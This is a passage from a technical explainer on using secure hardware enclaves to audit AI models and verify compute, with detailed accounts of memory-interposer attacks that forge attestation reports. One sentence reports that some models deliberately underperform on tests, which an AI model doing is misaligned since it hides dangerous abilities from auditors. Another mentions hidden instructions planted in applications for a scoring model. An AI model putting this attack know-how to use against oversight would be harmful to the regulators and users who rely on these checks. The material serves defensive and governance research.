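2. Evaluation. The owner sends the model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. The auditor has shown these to the regulator but not to the owner. The enclave runs everything in a sandbox, a confined area where neither side's code can interfere with the measurements. The test program may output only one combined score.

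3. Publication. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, and the statement goes into a transparency log. When the owner later offers the model to users, the enclave that serves it fetches this statement, compares the hashes and shuts down if they differ. Each answer then comes with signed evidence of the model and its score.

The signed data has to include the score, or somebody could attach a better one. Schnabl and colleagues say that theirs does, but their pseudocode signs only the two hashes, so a developer who copied it literally would leave the score unsigned.

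The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with four processor cores and no GPU. It ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per parameter. The team gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; XSum, which asks for short summaries; and ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, some meant to provoke toxic replies.

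| | Enclave | Four cores, no enclave | NVIDIA L40S GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per parameter | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Time for 100,000 tokens | 15 hours | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

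The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because Nitro needed a larger server, with half its cores outside the enclave. Most of the delay came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for a CPU without the enclave. Their own prices make the enclave about 48 times as expensive as a GPU. They expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Later tests of those chips found overheads of a few percent for large models, which suggests that this estimate was too high.

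The scores inside and outside the enclave differ slightly because the model picks its words partly at random. The compressed and full models differ more, by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU. This weakens the preparation stage, whose signed statement proves where the compressed model came from but not that it behaves like the original. The hospital's auditor could avoid the problem by testing the full 140 GB model on a B200.

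### Attesting how a model was trained

A regulator may also want to know what data went into a model, or whether the version on sale is a modified copy of one it has approved. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can attest to such facts using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. For each operation, the enclave hashes the inputs and outputs, then signs the hashes along with the operation's name and the GPU's report. When a model is tested, for example, the signed data covers the weights, the tokenizer, the questions and the score.

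Verifiers can combine these statements. For example, one might show that the owner made version B by training version A further on a certain dataset, and another that version B produced a particular answer.

Training data is harder to hash than a model. It may not fit in the enclave's memory, so it stays on a disk that the operator controls, and the operator could alter a record after the enclave has checked it. The enclave therefore has to hash each record as it reads it. But training usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. The system multiplies the hashes instead, because the order of multiplication does not matter:

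*h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × *h*(*d*₃ ‖ 3) × … mod *q*

Here *d*₁ is the first record, *h* is a hash function that turns a record into a number, and "mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime *q*. Suppose three records give 3, 5 and 7, and *q* is 11. The product of these numbers is 105 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 6. If the operator changes the second record so that it gives 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. The real system uses a prime 2,048 bits long. It also includes each record's position in its hash, so the operator cannot rearrange the data unnoticed.

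This table shows how much longer each operation took than on the same confidential machine without these measurements:

| Operation | Data in enclave memory | Data read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistics on a collection of books | 0.02% | 74% |
| Training GPT-2, with 124 million parameters | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Further training of three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1 to 0.2% | 1.4 to 2.1% |
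| Running MMLU on Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2.6% | 12.6% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report overheads below 11% for common operations. They divide the added time by the duration of the longer, measured run, which makes the overheads look smaller. Even by this method, a few of their results exceed 11%. The largest overhead was for a single prompt to the Llama model, which took three times as long (43.3 seconds instead of 14.5) but which they report as an overhead of 66%.

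Hashing the 15 GB model took nearly all of that extra time. At the same speed, hashing the hospital's 140 GB would take about four minutes, which is acceptable if the service does it once at startup. Hashing and attestation added 12.8% when spread over a 50-prompt conversation.

The team checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They did not consider side channels or physical attacks.

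### Looking inside the model

A score covers only a model's outputs, and an auditor may also want to examine the calculations that produced them. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe how Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, did this on a platform sold by their company, Tinfoil. In this "verifiable clean room", as they call it, the auditor supplies questions and code, the developer supplies the weights, and both receive proof of what ran.

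According to Tinfoil, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies a model's internal values as the model runs. Confidential mode slowed the model by 6.7% in normal operation and by 33.4% with the tool attached. The tool prevents the use of CUDA graphs, which normally avoid most of the slow crossings between the CPU and GPU.

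These percentages leave out most of the delay. In Tinfoil's more detailed timings, an unprotected run took 0.445 seconds without the tool and 1.567 seconds with it. Confidential mode raised the second figure to 2.168 seconds, so the audit ran at about a fifth of normal speed. Most of that slowdown came from the tool. The account doesn't name any developer that supplied secret weights. It is evidence that the software works at this scale, but a company worried about losing its weights might still refuse an audit.

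Such a company would worry about what the auditor can take away. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries at most nine bits of information. Internal values reveal far more. Part of a model's layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*:

*y* = *Wx*

An auditor who exported *x* and *y* for enough tokens could solve these equations for *W*. If *x* contains 8,192 numbers, 8,192 sufficiently varied tokens would be enough to copy the whole table.

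The enclave therefore has to limit what leaves it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives auditors the results of an analysis but not the raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much anyone could extract. Pour Demain's design also restricts and monitors exports. Another proposal, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, puts a trusted language model in the enclave as an intermediary. This could help with questions that are hard to write as a formal test, but one side might try to manipulate the model.

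### A public agency that uses a secret model

Sometimes a public body wants to keep its own model secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a research funder that uses AI to help score applications. Applicants who knew the model and scoring rules could tailor their applications to score well. But a rejected applicant should be able to check that the funder followed its declared procedure.

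In Bicakci's design, the funder publishes signed hashes of the model, rules and prompt in a transparency log when it adopts them, so it can't quietly change them later. When an application arrives, software hashes the file and removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, such as white letters on a white page. It records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned version. The enclave scores that version and signs a record linking both hashes to the model, the rules, the time and the result. A human panel makes the final decision, and an appeals board can check the record.

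The proposal includes no measurements from a working system. The cleaning happens outside the enclave, so the appeals board would have to repeat it to confirm that nothing important was removed. The funder could also score an application several times and keep the result it liked best, unless it had to log every attempt. Bicakci wants an independent body to maintain the list of approved hashes, and notes that attestation cannot show that the rules are fair.

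### From a good score to a safe model

Even if the transparency log shows that the owner's model handled all 500 of the auditor's files correctly, the hospital can't conclude that the model summarising its notes is safe.

The owner may have changed the model since the test, and the old score no longer applies after even a small amount of extra training. The hospital's software therefore has to check that the hash in the log matches the one the service reports, and that the system prompt and settings are the same as in the test.

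A perfect score also leaves room for rare mistakes. If the model fails on a share *p* of files, the chance that it passes all 500 is

(1 − *p*)^500

For *p* = 0.6%, this is about 5%. The test therefore cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of 0.6%, which would mean three bad summaries a day at this hospital. The calculation also assumes that the invented files resemble real ones. Outside doctors could say whether they do, but the files are secret, so the regulator has to judge the test without help or show it to a few chosen experts.

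Some models deliberately do worse in tests, as Schnabl and colleagues mention. This matters most when an auditor is looking for a dangerous ability, such as designing weapons, because a low score is then reassuring. The enclave would sign that score whether the model lacked the ability or hid it.

The owner can also inflate the score on a secret test, without seeing the questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. For example, 50 versions might each have a true score of 55% on questions of this kind. On any 500 questions, luck moves a score by about two points either way, so if the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 50 would score about 60%. An owner who runs the machine can also block an enclave's bad result from reaching the log. The regulator could require owners to register each test before it starts and limit how many times they may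 try.

These checks still require the developer to agree to a test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Enclaves weaken the argument that testing would expose the weights, but a developer may have other reasons to refuse.

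### Proving what a data centre is doing

Some laws depend on how much computation went into a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in the EU, the US and Britain have relied on developers to report their own figures, with no independent technical check.

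Workload attestation could let an enclave sign a statement about the job it ran, for example that a training run stayed below a limit, that a model took a required safety test, or that training did not use a banned dataset. Proving that a dataset was absent is difficult because changing one letter of a banned file gives it a new hash. The verifier would need an approved program in the enclave to search the training data for near copies.

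Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Ansari grades ordinary commercial attestation "near-term" but workload attestation for regulators "requires R&D", which is for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. The main reason Ansari gives is that GPU enclaves could not yet span several GPUs.

That reason is out of date, since Tinfoil and others have run protected models on eight GPUs. Prototypes can now also attest tests and small training runs. But the verdict still seems right for the largest training runs, which use thousands of chips. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained a model with only 124 million parameters on one GPU and left training across many machines to later research.

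### Chips that nobody declared

A company could hide work in a second virtual machine or on chips in another building, and every report from its declared enclaves would still be correct. A regulator who wants to know everything the company is computing therefore needs evidence beyond those reports.

A small omission can matter. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, whose owner hides 1% of the work. The hidden share is 10¹⁷ operations per second. A treaty proposed by MIRI, the research institute, has a strict limit of 10²⁴ operations, which the owner would reach in

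10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

If inspectors know about a chip, they can test whether it has spare capacity. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to do this without trusting the chip, its owner or any enclave. In one method, the inspector sends the GPU two random tables of numbers to multiply and times the reply, which should be late if the GPU is secretly doing other work. Another method requires the GPU to hash a large block of data so quickly that the data must be in its own memory, which leaves less room for a hidden model. The paper presents these measurements as indicators of use, not proof, and some of the tests consume considerable power.

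Inspectors can also pick declared jobs at random and run them again, or compare declared work with a building's electricity use and network traffic. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

None of these methods can find a chip that inspectors don't know about. To find such chips, governments would need to register chips from the factory onwards and inspect the places where they might be. A chip can also help prove its location by answering a coded message from a nearby server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km from the server.

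A developer might also hide a large training run by splitting it among several cloud companies. Ansari notes that the developers of BLOOM, an open model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have disguised the work as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. Cloud companies would have to share their records to notice that the jobs were part of the same training run.

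### When the two sides are rival states

Enclaves used to verify an AI treaty would be more exposed to attack than those used under a hospital contract, because the inspected country would own the machines and could take them apart in a government laboratory. Ansari does not think treaty hardware has to withstand such attacks completely. Nuclear inspectors use equipment that reveals tampering, and a similar standard could work for chips, because it would be very hard to alter thousands of them one by one without being noticed.

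The manufacturers' keys are a harder political problem. If a treaty between the United States and China relied on NVIDIA's keys, Chinese inspectors would have to believe that the American government had not obtained false reports from an American company. Gloria Z thinks rivals are unlikely to agree to rely only on manufacturers from one country, and considers this root of trust one of the hardest problems to solve. Open chip designs and keys shared among several parties might help.

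Another option is to run the same test on several makes of chip, including at least one that each side trusts. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this for audits. Each side could then believe the report from the hardware it prefers. But the weights and test questions would have to go into every machine, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

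## Judging the risk from someone who can touch the server

A server's main memory sits on removable modules. Someone with a few minutes at the machine can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot to watch or change the data passing between the processor and memory. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four such attacks on Intel's and AMD's server enclaves, each needing about $1,000 of equipment or less. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. Projects that relied on enclaves had often dismissed the danger as a laboratory problem.

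### What enclaves lost when they grew

Intel's early SGX enclaves on PCs could protect up to 512 MB of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, while the server version protects up to 1 TB. The hospital's 140 GB of weights are more than 270 times the old limit. To protect so much memory at an acceptable speed, the chip makers gave up encryption that varies with every write. They also gave up freshness, the assurance that the processor is reading the latest version of its data.

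The old encryption mixed a counter into each write, so the same data looked different every time the processor stored it. Server chips use AES-XTS, which mixes in the memory address but no counter, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. If a program keeps a patient's HIV test result at a fixed address, an observer sees only two encrypted values there. An observer who learns which one means "positive" can read the result without the key. A doctor's free-text notes are harder to read this way because they seldom repeat exactly. Cryptographic keys are more exposed than notes because software often processes a key in small pieces that have few possible values.

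*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains freshness by comparing server memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If somebody stops the owner from writing a new line, the old line stays, and the owner later reads it as current. Encrypted memory has the same weakness because old data decrypts just as well as new data.

Small enclaves got freshness from a tree of hashes, similar to the one Tinfoil uses to check weights, with the root kept inside the processor. Weights stay the same while a model runs, but main memory changes constantly, and every write changes the hashes all the way up to the root. In a simple tree over 64-byte blocks, where each hash covers eight items below it, the number of levels is

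log₈(memory size / 64 bytes)

rounded up. This gives 8 levels for 512 MB and 12 for 1 TB. With 8-byte hashes, the tree for 1 TB would also take up more than 140 GB, about as much as the hospital's whole model. The processor can skip some of this work by keeping recent hashes close at hand. Even so, Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2023), in *SecDDR*, call such trees impractical for large memories. The Battering RAM researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), say that Intel and AMD left out freshness checks "in favor of larger protected memory sizes", and that a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption.

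### Four attacks compared

WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Both worked on DDR4, an older generation of memory. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel describes them as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. Later the same month, TEE.fail, by the WireTap group, reached newer DDR5 memory. DDRop then showed that an attacker could change the contents of DDR5 memory as well as observe them.

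| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Interposer | Observes data | Changes what the processor reads and writes | Observes data | Changes what the memory stores |
| Equipment cost | About $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Access | Direct access to the hardware | Direct access and control of the server's software | Direct access and control of the operating system | One brief visit and control of the server's software |
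| Products affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers obtained | Contents of SGX memory, including attestation keys | Power to read and write SGX memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine | Private memory of a TDX virtual machine, and a signed report with a false measurement |

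The low prices do not include skilled labour. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000, and DDRop's $159 is the price per set in a batch of ten and excludes design and assembly. But the DDRop team has released its board designs and attack code, so a later attacker would not have to repeat the research.

To carry out TEE.fail or DDRop, an attacker needs both physical access to the server and control of the operating system or hypervisor. A cleaner with a key to the server room has only the physical access. The cloud company controls both the software and the building.

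TEE.fail also got past two defences the hospital might have counted on. Intel rated the machines as fully up to date when Chuang and colleagues extracted their keys, so checking the patch level would not have revealed the risk. AMD's newest processors hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the researchers could still observe it on the wires to the memory.

The equipment for TEE.fail was bulky and slowed the memory down, which an alert operator could notice, while DDRop's board is compact and runs at full speed. After the first physical visit, the attacker can do the rest through software, and the attack doesn't require a bug in the targeted virtual machine.

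### What Intel's stronger mode would stop

TDX has two modes for protecting memory. The default, logical integrity, relies on access rules inside the processor. The optional one, cryptographic integrity, adds a check value to the data so the processor can detect many changes made outside it.

The DDRop researchers showed two attacks, both only in the default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). They read another virtual machine's private memory, and they switched a production virtual machine into debug mode, which let the host copy its memory in readable form. They then restored the original data, and the machine's attestation still looked normal, so it would have passed the hospital's check for debug mode.

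The false report worked in both modes. To produce it, the attacker starts a virtual machine with any software they like and gives it the measurement of an approved program. The processor then signs a report containing that measurement.

This is the more worrying result for the hospital. The stronger mode would help protect a virtual machine that already holds patient notes, but the hospital's computer could still send notes to a different machine that passes every check on the software. A false report could also cause the model owner's key service to release the key to the weights.

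### A genuine GPU report from another computer

An attacker who breaks the processor's enclave can read the traffic to and from the GPU without breaking the GPU itself. NVIDIA's driver keeps its keys for the GPU link in the confidential virtual machine, so anyone who can read that machine's memory can decrypt the traffic.

If the processor's report is false, there may be no protected GPU in the server. An NVIDIA report shows that some GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, but the news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points out that the report does not tie the GPU to a particular virtual machine. Normally the approved software on the processor makes that connection. With a false processor report, the hospital no longer knows what software is making the connection, and that software can pass on a report from somebody else's GPU that carries a genuine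 NVIDIA signature.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, the open-source software behind the private services of Phala, NEAR AI and Venice. They ran a language model chat program and a programming notebook without any enclave, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation using a report from a different computer.

Someone with a stolen attestation key can commit this fraud far from the chip it came from, by signing a report for any machine, even one with another manufacturer's processor. The hospital's software would find the right random number, an approved measurement, debug mode off and certificates leading to Intel. Intel would not have revoked the certificates, because nobody would know about the theft. Only the check on who owns the machine could still stop the thief, who would need a key from a chip on the cloud company's list to pass it.

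### The manufacturers' answers

Intel and AMD do not dispute the 2025 results. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which responds to a report from a group that included some of the Battering RAM researchers.

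Intel (2025) says that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public list of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel had already described this limit in a 2021 paper, and it took the same position in its announcement on TEE.fail. It recommends the cryptographic integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

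The DDRop team informed both companies before publishing. The attack is already covered by the companies' stated exclusions. Intel's 2025 statement mentions a warning from the security company Fortanix that an attack with an interposer could replay old data. Less than a year later, DDRop demonstrated a working attack that exploits the lack of replay protection.

Manufacturers sometimes release fixes for attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for another attack that requires physical access. AMD considered the attack outside its promises but supplied the fixes as an extra layer of defence. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update. Memory encryption, however, is built into the chip, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change it on current processors.

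The sales material is less careful. In its annual platform security report, Intel (2026) advertises confidential computing with TDX Connect as "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads". It also promotes the fact that AMD disclosed 77% more flaws in its confidential-computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025. A count of firmware flaws doesn't measure the risk from interposers, which exploit the design of the memory encryption. As KU Leuven notes, cloud providers adopt these products to shield data even from the provider itself, and the provider controls physical access to the servers.

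Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to guard against. One of his readers, Rob Stubbs, replied that their main benefits are protection from malicious software on the same machine and proof of what is running. He added that full physical protection would need the tamper defences found in hardware security modules, the specialised devices that banks and others use to guard keys. Stubbs describes fairly what the hardware can do, but a customer who reads "end-to-end protection" would reasonably expect it to cover physical access, as Schneier does.

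Software can reduce one of the weaknesses. According to a news article quoted by another of Schneier's readers, the TEE.fail researchers suggest storing a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data so that the encrypted result does not repeat. This doubles the memory needed, which might be acceptable for a few keys, but 140 GB of weights would become 280 GB. It also would not provide freshness, because an old counter still matches its old data.

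### Proving where the server is

Ordinary attestation identifies the processor and the software it runs, but not the building it is in. Proof of cloud adds signed evidence that the processor belongs to a named data-centre operator. *Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, compares a design from Intel with one from Flashbots, where they both work.

In Intel's design, Platform Ownership Endorsements, a server generates an identity number when the operator installs it, and the operator signs a statement that the server with this number is part of its fleet. The hardware includes the number in each attestation report, and the hospital's software checks that it matches the one in the signed statement.

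Flashbots' design, Data Center Execution Assurance, uses a second security chip in the server, a TPM. The TPM and the processor's enclave each measure some of the same software, and the verifier compares the results. The design also limits how long the server may take to answer the verifier's questions, which makes it harder to pass them to a machine elsewhere. Unlike Intel's version, it can also check the hypervisor, but it takes more work to install.

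Some cloud providers already supply part of this evidence. Microsoft's Azure issues signed verdicts on enclaves, and Google signs certificates for the virtual TPMs on its servers, but each service works only within that company's cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, calls Azure's service "a proprietary black box" and points out that customers are trusting Microsoft's signature.

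All these methods add the cloud company to the list of trusted parties, and Flashbots' version also adds the maker of the TPM. With proof of cloud, the hospital trusts the company to guard the building and keep an accurate inventory, but still doesn't have to trust it with readable data. That is less trust than an ordinary cloud customer has to place in the company, though more than the phrase "even from the cloud provider" suggests.

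The evidence can go out of date. If a dishonest operator took a registered server out of the building, it would still pass until the signed statement expired or somebody corrected the inventory. Short expiry dates would limit how long this could last. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, in which customers accept only specific processors they know are in a secure place. That is practical for a hospital with one dedicated server, but harder for a service that moves requests among thousands of servers.

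### The same server in four places

In a large cloud, the hospital mainly has to worry about a technician with unusual access, tampering before delivery, or a government that orders the company to open a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list all three as ways to install an interposer. A lone technician would also need control of the server's software, so the attack is harder if different people manage the hardware and the software. Cameras and locked racks also make it harder. The hospital can reasonably use such a cloud with proof of location and the stronger memory mode, but it should not expect the enclave to protect it from the company's management or from a court order that management obeys.

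An unknown host is much riskier. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server that passes attestation, and their operators can profit from cheating while nobody watches the machine. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator on BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, could extract secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. On another network, Secret, every validating server held the same master key, so the researchers needed to break only one enclave to expose the whole network's confidential data. A model owner who gave the same weights to 100 unknown hosts would face a similar risk. The hospital should not send notes to such a host based on an attestation report alone.

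If the model runs in the hospital's basement, the notes stay with the hospital, and the risk is to the model owner's weights. The hospital's administrators control the software and can spend a weekend alone with the machine. Proof of location would only confirm that the server is where they can reach it. Seals and surprise inspections might reveal an interposer, unless somebody has removed it after copying the weights. Current server processors do not meet RAND's condition that an enclave must resist physical attack. If the weights are worth the price of such an attack, their owner should keep them out of the basement or supply a less valuable model.

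A state under inspection has the same physical access, plus the resources of a national laboratory. It wants a forbidden training run to produce a report that describes a permitted one, and may have no interest in reading secrets. DDRop's false measurement demonstrates this kind of deception on a small scale. Evidence of location signed by the state's own data centre would be worthless to the other side.

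Ansari argued that a state could hardly tamper with thousands of chips unnoticed. This argument is weaker if inspectors accept a report from any genuine chip, because the state could then open one server, steal its key, and sign false reports for all its machines. Inspectors could instead register every chip before installation and match each report to its own chip, which would force the state to extract a key from every chip it wanted to lie about. They would also need to seal the servers from the start, because the state could remove the interposer after extracting a key, and a later inspection of the memory slots would find nothing.

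## What the chip manufacturer can do, and what would limit it

AMD and NVIDIA, which made the chips in the hospital's server, hold the keys that most of the hospital's checklist depends on. They can use those keys from anywhere, so guards and locked racks, which can keep an attacker away from the server, don't protect against them. ANSSI treats the manufacturer, its suppliers and anyone powerful enough to coerce them as a separate class of attacker, and notes that confidential computing offers no guarantee of stopping them.

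### The signatures behind one prompt

Before the hospital sends any notes, its software relies on several kinds of signed statement from each manufacturer. One covers microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its maker can update. The hospital's server has an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, but many other servers use Intel processors.

| What the manufacturer signs | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
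|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the chip | A certificate for each processor's key | A certificate for each processor at a given firmware version | A certificate for a key burned into each GPU |
| Firmware | Microcode and the TDX module | Microcode and the security processor's firmware | Firmware for the GPU's control and security processors |
| Patch level | A list that rates each version | The version in the chip's certificate | Files of reference values |
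| Withdrawn certificates | Lists to download | Lists to download | Answers to online queries |
| Verdict on a whole report | Intel Trust Authority | Left to the customer or another company | NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service |

The services in the last row are optional. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, an evaluation of Intel and NVIDIA hardware on Google's cloud by the security company CENSUS, used both services alongside open-source tools. A hospital that runs all the checks itself still needs the manufacturers' certificates and lists.

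Gu and colleagues traced NVIDIA's part of the process on an H100. The check uses five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and identity key, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root. The checking software replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then asks an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates has been revoked, and compares up to 64 measurements in the GPU's report with files from another NVIDIA service. NVIDIA therefore signs both the firmware and the list of firmware that the hospital should accept. Some GPUs have an extra controller, made by Microchip, which checks the first piece of firmware as the GPU starts.

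A key inside the chip signs the attestation report. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024), a draft research agenda, lists six assumptions behind today's enclaves. One is that nobody, including the manufacturer, learned the chip's secret during production, which the hospital has no way to check.

A few signatures come from parties other than the manufacturer. The cloud company signs its list of machines, the model owner signs its list of weight files, and the operator of the transparency log signs the entries for approved software. A manufacturer that wanted to deceive the hospital would have to get past those signatures too.

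### From signatures to powers

AMD could use its certificate key to make an ordinary computer pass as a protected server. It would generate a new key pair, certify it as belonging to a genuine processor, and use the new private key to sign a report containing the approved measurement and the hospital's random number. Allen and colleagues point out that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing such reports together. They would still have to redirect the hospital's connection to the false machine, either with the cloud company's help or by interfering with the network. The false machine would also be missing from the cloud company's signed list.

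A manufacturer could use its firmware key to sign an update for genuine servers that copies protected memory or weakens its encryption, and every operator who installed it would expose customers' data. Outsiders would find such an update hard to recognise. NVIDIA keeps most of this software closed, and its public descriptions do not always agree. According to Gu and colleagues, an NVIDIA talk assigned attestation to one security processor in the GPU, while the company's patents assign it to another. The researchers could not inspect the system to determine which was correct.

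A manufacturer can also take a service offline. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate, the chip keeps working, but the hospital's software will reject it. An outage at NVIDIA's revocation server has the same effect if the software requires a new response for every check. The hospital could accept responses up to a day old, but then a stolen key might also keep working for a day after NVIDIA revoked it.

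Governments already restrict who may use these chips. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, reports a November 2026 rule meant to stop companies from avoiding American export limits by renting the hardware over the internet. The rule covers access to servers, not attestation keys, but a government that wanted to cut off a foreign data centre could press the manufacturer to revoke the data centre's certificates. Customers who check attestation reports would then leave.

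Some proposals would make the power to refuse much stronger. Ansari describes a design in which small security blocks scattered across a chip would each shut off essential circuits when a licensed allowance of computation ran out. Whoever signed the licences could then stop the chip itself, instead of only its proof of identity. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari says this kind of on-chip metering still needs research and development.

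### Deciding which attacks count

A manufacturer's threat model determines which weaknesses it promises to fix. *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026), prepared for a talk proposing a new research group, lists severity scores that reflect this. WireTap and TEE.fail, which both use an interposer, received no CVE number. Intel gave 2.5 out of 10 to TDXdown, which follows a protected program one instruction at a time. AMD gave 5.3 to BadRAM, which uses an altered memory module. Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP from April 2026, received 5.9, even though it needs only software and worked every time the researchers tried it.

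The low scores may come from the standard scoring system rather than bad faith. It subtracts points when an attacker must already control the machine. That makes sense for ordinary software, which usually can't protect itself from such an attacker, but an enclave is supposed to. A hospital that installs updates in order of severity could therefore fix Fabricked only after dozens of flaws that pose less risk to its notes.

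Independent testing could take some of these decisions away from the manufacturers. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which approved laboratories test products against published security requirements. ANSSI found in October 2025 that none of the AMD, Arm or Intel server enclaves had been evaluated under it. The scheme also had no requirements for enclaves that are verified remotely, so customers had to rely on the manufacturers' documents and on researchers looking for vulnerabilities.

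### Holding a key is different from seeing the notes

The hospital's traffic goes to the cloud company's data center, and neither AMD nor NVIDIA receives a copy. NVIDIA's revocation server can record when someone checked a particular GPU, but it receives no patient data.

Even a secret copy of the chip's key would be of limited use, because the key signs reports and does not encrypt notes. Suppose AMD had kept a copy and a spy agency had recorded a year of the hospital's encrypted traffic. The agency still couldn't decrypt the recordings, since the two computers agree on new encryption keys for each connection and then discard them. The copied key would only let it impersonate the server from then on. Allen and colleagues similarly write that a manufacturer and an agency could slip a false enclave into a service, but could not necessarily decrypt the contents of a real one already running.

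A manufacturer has to prepare an attack and target it at someone to get the notes, whereas the administrator of an ordinary cloud server can read a customer's memory at any time.

### Error, theft, malice and legal orders

The same power can do harm for quite different reasons, and the public record is very uneven.

| Cause | Documented | Possible, with no public case |
|---|---|---|
| Error | AMD's microcode check, Intel's ÆPIC Leak, AMD certificates for chips with leaked keys | A similar flaw in a GPU's signature checks |
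| Stolen keys | Keys from individual processors | Theft of the key that signs a manufacturer's certificates or firmware |
| Malice | None involving enclaves | An employee who plants a flaw or certifies a false device |
| Legal order | None involving enclaves | A secret order to sign altered firmware or a false certificate |

AMD's processors are supposed to accept microcode only if AMD has signed it. In September 2024, Google's security team reported that the check relied on an unsuitable hash function, a flaw now listed as CVE-2024-56161. AMD's signature covers only an update's hash, so it is also valid for any other update constructed to have the same hash. An attacker with administrator control of a server could therefore make the processor run microcode that AMD had never seen, without stealing AMD's key or persuading the company to misuse it.

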